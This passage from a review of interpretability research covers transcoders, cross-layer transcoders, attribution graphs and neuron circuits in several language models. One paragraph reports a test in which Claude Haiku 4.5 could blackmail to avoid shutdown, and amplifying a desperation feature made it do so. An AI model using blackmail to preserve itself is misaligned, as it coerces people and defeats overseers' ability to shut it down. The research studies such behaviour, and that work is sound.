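Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked this way. But some pairs with extremely small weights rose to the top merely because they often fired together. The measure also handles suppression badly, because if one feature always switches another off, the two never fire together and their connection scores zero. And because the averages come from a sample of text, TWERA brings back some of the dependence on chosen inputs that the 2024 group had wanted to avoid.

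The raw weights worked best on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. This removed most of the interference, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. They could also plot exactly which sums activated each feature. Features for a single number fed into "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which fed into features for sums ending in 5.

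The lookup step follows from the form of a transcoder. Before its threshold is applied, a feature that takes two numbers as input adds a term for the first to a term for the second. Suppose it fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four terms, so the feature must also fire on at least one of them, even though neither sums to 5. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the CLT needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations.

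Outside such narrow domains, the team found most prompt-independent connections hard to understand. They wrote that circuit research should aim for units and connections that are valid everywhere, and that their own work fell short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". Other researchers have continued to work with the weights. PaperNotes' *Circuit Insights* summarises WeightLens, a method that uses the weights to find the tokens a transcoder feature reliably responds to and relies less on example texts.

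### The missing explanation of attention

Like the 2024 circuits, attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why the model attended to a particular token, which is sometimes the most interesting part. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Researchers had explained this kind of copying in small models years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

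Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. An attention head's score depends on the vectors at two positions, the one that is looking for information (the query) and the one that might supply it (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_{i,j} z_i\,z_j\;\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

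Here $i$ runs over features at the query position, $j$ over features at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier copied the information that the previous token was "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". When the team suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at the key position, only in the important heads, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

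Kamath and colleagues had to give up transcoders to find out which attention heads matter for a given edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes through attention heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. The team avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only from one layer to the next. They had also tried multi-token transcoders, which Anthropic had introduced on its Transformer Circuits Thread in April 2025 to imitate attention layers, but these accumulated too much error. With SAEs, the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues acknowledged that attributions might therefore be specific to the prompt, the problem that had led Dunefsky and colleagues to transcoders.

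### Results on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The main application of CLTs was a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

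Another graph suggested that the model plans rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the CLT lacked the right features or the model had not planned ahead.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. An experienced analyst might see the main mechanism within ten minutes but usually needed one to two hours to get the overall picture. If a safety audit using the method found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat this as only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. The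 2024 group had hoped to establish whether a feature accounts for all of a model's deception, and that was still far off.

### Open tools and replications

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote an open-source version of the method, which Anthropic announced on 29 May in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It worked with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Decode Research added an interface on its website, Neuronpedia, where users can make graphs without their own hardware. The first release used per-layer transcoders, including ones that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma, and support for CLTs came later. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time the five-organisation group reported its results. That group also found the two-step route through Texas in Gemma 2 2B, again with shortcuts beside it.

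Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2. The researchers' CLT found interpretable features without special adjustment, and they considered the method validated. But many features responded only to a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This account differed from the one Hanna and colleagues had reached by studying neurons. The narrow features may partly reflect the CLT's training, which rewards sparsity.

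### Does Anthropic still use them?

Anthropic still used CLTs in 2026, but no longer as the standard basis for its graphs. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They took their features from a crosscoder, a related network that learns one set of features for several layers. Ten of these features tracked the number of characters in the line, but they found it simpler to describe the count as a position along a single curve in the model's vector space.

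In February 2026, Anthropic listed attribution graphs among the methods it had tried in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In June, it described building such graphs from SAE features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, also describes an SAE on a middle layer, with gradients used to identify the features that mattered. Outside Anthropic, Neuronpedia (2026) had added circuit tracing with attention by mid-May.

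CLTs remained useful when researchers needed to know how features were connected. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic compared features that looked alike but had different effects. Two features fired on the word "green" when Claude answered a question about the colour of grass, but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed. Anthropic used TWERA to trace the difference and found that the other feature mainly fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages.

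The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which one in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream connections. Ten groups are too few to be confident in the improvement, and the guesses were still far from reliable.

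The researchers also applied the approach to Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. They compared several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature led the model to blackmail when they increased its activation.

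## Do transcoder circuits match what the model itself computes?

Transcoder circuits only partly match what the model computes. When researchers change a feature inside the original model, the effects a layer or so later are usually close to what the circuit predicts, but the predictions get much worse over many layers. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also reproduce a multi-step computation through a shortcut that the model doesn't use. In the later layers of several open models, most of the measurable agreement between a transcoder and its MLP layer comes from features that nearly copy single neurons.

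Fidelity measures whether a replacement model gives the same outputs as the original, while mechanistic faithfulness is whether it reaches them by the same internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues test for faithfulness by making the same change in the original and replacement models and comparing the effects. They warn that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text could have learned a different function, and that the difference would show only on unusual inputs.

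### Anthropic's own tests

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the attribution graph in turn and recorded how the later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graph predicted was 0.72. The graphs therefore predict fairly well which features most influence which others, although a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right.

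Some of the agreement in such experiments is nearly automatic. Suppose feature A activates B, which activates C. If the attention patterns are frozen, suppressing A must change the input to B by roughly the amount calculated from the weights, so the experiment tests the circuit only if it also measures whether C changes.

The case studies were also fairly coarse tests. The team usually changed whole groups of features, tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation instead of setting them to zero.

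In a broader test, the team made the same change to an early feature in the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared their internal states. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, as would two changes of equal size pointing about 37 degrees apart. Over later layers the directions diverged gradually, but the sizes became badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. The team suspected that the replacement's fixed normalisation was the cause. Per-layer transcoders scored similarly on direction. Their squared error was lower than the CLTs' after one layer but then grew slightly faster.

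For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT merges the chain of Copenhagen features, so its graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here, but the per-layer graph alone can't establish that it does.

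### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

In early 2026, a group of researchers tested CLTs on a toy network whose computation they knew exactly, because they had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first of two MLP layers has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

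If a is true and b is false, $e$ is 1, and if b is true and a is false, $f$ is 1. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only when both XORs are true:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, including one for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. None of its second-layer features fired. Per-layer transcoders were also perfectly accurate, but their second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network, so the CLT's one-step circuit is wrong despite its perfect fidelity.

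A single step is enough because the following sum gives the right answer on all 16 inputs:

$$\sum_{\pm,\pm} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

When both XORs are true, $a-b$ and $c-d$ are each 2 or −2, so exactly one of the four terms is 4 − 3 = 1. When either XOR is false, every term is zero. The two methods can disagree on inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, if $a = 5$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network outputs 4 and the sum gives 6.

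The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it uses the joint norm (length) of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature with four decoder vectors of norm 1 has a joint norm of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total norm of 4. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger. Once a strongly active feature's penalty is near its ceiling, further decoder vectors add almost nothing to it, but activating another feature in a later layer adds a new penalty. The total penalty can therefore be lower when an early feature writes the final result directly than when a later feature computes it from the intermediate one.

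### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

If CLTs take the same kind of shortcut in language models, they should rely more on features in early layers. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT2-small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also traced several dozen prompts through existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from features in layers 0 and 1 with the CLT, but built up steadily across the layers with per-layer transcoders.

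The choice of transcoder can change an analyst's conclusions. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". The graph built with per-layer transcoders included late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling", and doing the same on an invented licence had a similar effect. This suggests that the model combines ordinary grammar with a small memorised correction. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had no similar features, and it made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

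The researchers described their evidence from language models as indirect, because nobody knows the models' true circuits. The CLT might be right about the licence, and the per-layer transcoders might show an intermediate step that the model doesn't compute. The intervention makes this less likely, since the verb features did affect the model's answer, but it is only one example.

One critic pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether the missing step mattered. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps. Another objection was that the CLT might simply have missed one feature in the licence example. The researchers answered that the CLT's loss makes such gaps systematic, but agreed that they needed more cases.

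Another critic cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and wanted to see the toy CLT fail on non-binary inputs. The researchers liked this test but thought it was too narrow to define unfaithfulness. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and a circuit describing how one works would still be wrong for the other.

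The most direct remedy they proposed is to penalise the norm of each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for four vectors of norm 1 is 4 instead of 2. Someone who informally tried this on Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The researchers also suggested letting each feature write only to the next few layers, or rewarding features that track the activations of real neurons.

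Early layers also get extra features when sparsity is enforced differently. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B that keeps the 360 strongest features per token across the whole model. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features, nearly as many as the middle layers that were hardest to reconstruct, although its own output was easy to reconstruct. The last layer averaged 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues linked the early surplus to how little of this 360-feature budget it takes to write to many later layers.

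Their CLT had a replacement score of 0.617, compared with 0.577 for one that kept ten features in every layer. But a shortcut can also raise this score, because shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes. CLTs' higher replacement scores in Anthropic's tests could therefore come partly from skipped steps.

### Circuits made of raw neurons

Neurons are the model's own units, so a circuit made of them can't contain an invented feature. Researchers had mostly avoided neuron circuits because they expected them to be too large and too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they could be much smaller than expected.

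They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, so the circuits were about as compact as those built from SAE features.

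The result depended on two choices. Some earlier comparisons had treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations right after the nonlinearity, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used RelP, an attribution method that replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the prompt in question. They argued that Ameisen and colleagues had not tested neurons fairly because they never ran their gradient-based tracing on neurons without an activation threshold. But the agreement experiment compared neurons with SAEs, so it doesn't show that neurons are better than transcoders.

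The team also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic tracing selected 257 neurons, and the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups similar to Anthropic's, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of a group altered the model's top answer in every case but one, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 such questions tested, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

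Neurons also partly provide the input-invariant connections that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted. The direct connection from one neuron to another in a later layer is a dot product of weights, as it is between transcoder features. However, Llama and most other current models have gated MLP layers, where each neuron multiplies two different values computed from its input, so the effect of an earlier neuron still depends on the prompt. The circuits are also still large, and Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete one has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

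### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may be relearning some of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many neuron features, which are features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. For a match, they required a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test.

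In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of the features but 64% of the activations. In attribution graphs built with nine of the transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes for eight transcoders and about 38% for the ninth. They made up at most a third of the early-layer nodes.

To see which features match the layer's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features, where $d_i$ is a feature's decoder vector and $e_i$ its encoder vector. For a simple ReLU layer, it is a similar sum over the active neurons, where $v_j$ is a neuron's output weights and $w_j$ its input weights:

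$$J_{TC} = \sum_{i\ \mathrm{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}, \qquad J_{MLP} = \sum_{j\ \mathrm{active}} v_j\,w_j^{\top}$$

A neuron feature contributes almost the same term to the Jacobian, up to scale, as the neuron it copies. Other features could help match the layer's Jacobian by representing combinations of neurons, but they contributed little in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was about 0.3, both with all features and with neuron features alone. With only the remaining features, it was about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the most active raw neurons gave a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did.

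If a transcoder finds the model's real units, retraining it from a different random seed should produce mostly the same features. The pair trained transcoders for layer 22 twice and counted the features that closely matched between runs. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

| Type | Features | Shared between seeds | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
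| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

Expanding the TopK transcoder from 256,000 to a million features added very few shared features. Most of the shared features in the smaller TopK transcoders were neuron features, as were about half of those in the largest. The JumpReLU transcoder, which uses the same activation function as Anthropic's CLTs, is an important exception because it had 67,000 shared features, most of which did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what these features represent, so their results don't show that only neuron features are reproducible.

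They also checked an addition circuit that other researchers had traced to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%, and removing 87 related transcoder features reduced it to 31%. Removing only the 24 of those features that least resembled the neurons had no noticeable effect. Here the transcoder found the right mechanism but spread it over more units and included some that seemed to contribute nothing.

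### Why did Anthropic find that transcoders beat neurons?

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that CLTs and per-layer transcoders were both substantially better than neurons on all their measures. The 2026 comparison treated neurons differently in three ways:

- **Sign.** A neuron in a gated layer can have large positive or large negative activations, and these respond to different inputs. The pair counted them as two separate units.
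- **Selection.** Anthropic had set neurons below a fixed threshold to zero. The pair kept the $k$ most active neurons in each layer, because typical activations in some models grow about tenfold from early to late layers.
- **Correction.** They trained a matrix to adjust the output of the remaining neurons, so that it came closer to the original layer's output and preserved the model's predictions.

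On Gemma 3 4B, neurons still did worse than transcoders until the correction was added. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. But because the correction is trained partly on those predictions, some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the neurons.

Even with the correction, transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately on Gemma 3 4B. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, though TopK transcoders did not. Neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but weaker activations were more mixed.

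Transcoders had their clearest advantage on specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the feature or neuron that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with Gemma Scope features and for almost none with neurons. The advantage depended heavily on training, since two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B reached only 21.7% and 2.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski were also unsure how far the original model really represents such features.

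Transcoders can sometimes separate meanings that are mixed in neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond to "red" alone.

The pair's main results cover dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP layer. They did only preliminary work on models that send each token to a few of many smaller MLPs, as many of the largest open models do. Their comparison of Jacobians is also a first-order test. It measures the effect of very small changes, so a feature that scores poorly could still matter when researchers switch it off completely.

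Most of the transcoders were per-layer. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. One would expect this if cross-layer connections were often shortcuts, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the original models skip the same steps.
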